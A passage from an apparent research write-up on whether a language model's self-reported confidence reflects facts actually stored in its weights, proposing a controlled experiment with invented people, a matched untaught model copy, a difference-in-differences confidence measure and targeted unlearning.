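| The model lost it | Wrong answer or refusal | No better than for facts it never learned | Confidence may have followed the loss |
| The model has it but doesn't produce it | Wrong answer or refusal | Often better than for facts it never learned | A fair forecast of the answer, but not of what is stored |
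| Training added a refusal | Refusal | Depends on whether the fact survives | The model may only have learned what to reply |

P(IK) predicts whether the model will answer correctly, so a low value is accurate for a fact that the model can no longer produce, even if the fact remains in the weights. A test of whether the model monitors its memory would have to measure both whether the model can produce the fact and whether the fact remains in the weights.

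### A test that would separate the explanations

A better experiment could use invented people. Documents about a botanist called Tilda Marrow might give her birthplace but never mention her employer, while those about an engineer called Ivo Penhale would give his employer but not his birthplace. A few hundred people would follow each pattern, so the model would be taught one of the two facts about each person. Every name would appear equally often, and the taught facts would include as many birthplaces as employers. Familiarity with a name or a kind of question would then not indicate which answers the model had learned.

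The model would learn facts about invented people from documents and would not see the test questions until the test. Its confidence training would use only real trivia. Researchers would check its accuracy again at the end, in case the confidence training had erased the facts.

A second copy of the model would read documents of the same length, with the same names, but with the taught facts left out. It would receive the same confidence training. Write *T* for the questions about taught facts, *U* for the rest, and *c̄*<sub>1</sub> and *c̄*<sub>2</sub> for the two copies' average confidence. The effect of the knowledge is then:

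$$D=\bigl[\bar c_1(T)-\bar c_1(U)\bigr]-\bigl[\bar c_2(T)-\bar c_2(U)\bigr]$$

If the first copy averages 70% on taught facts and 40% on the others, and the second averages 45% and 40%, *D* is 30 − 5 = 25 percentage points. The second copy learned none of the answers, so its five-point difference comes from the questions themselves. Subtracting removes this difference even if we don't know which cue produced it.

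A positive *D* would show that confidence follows knowledge, but the average could hide failures on individual facts. Researchers should therefore also calculate the AUROC within the taught facts, since the first copy will have learned only some of them. A model that only detects that it has read something relevant would also be confident about the facts it failed to learn.

They could then make the first copy forget half of what it had learned, using a method that includes no examples of refusal. They could use multiple-choice and related questions to check whether the facts were gone. If the model monitors its knowledge, its confidence should fall for the forgotten facts and stay the same for the others. A control group of real facts, untouched throughout, would reveal any general damage of the kind Anand found.

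Most of the parts for such an experiment already exist. Kirchenbauer and colleagues provide a method for generating invented documents with matching questions, and code to produce new ones. Park and colleagues kept confidence training separate from the new facts. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models on questions that only one could answer, but the models differed in all of their training, not just in a chosen set of facts. Gu and colleagues offer checks for hidden knowledge and for meaningless choices of "I don't know". None of these studies combines matched names, unseen questions and a copy of the model that was not taught the facts, which together would distinguish stored knowledge from familiarity. A first attempt need not take much computing time, since ESMA took less than four hours on two graphics processors for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.
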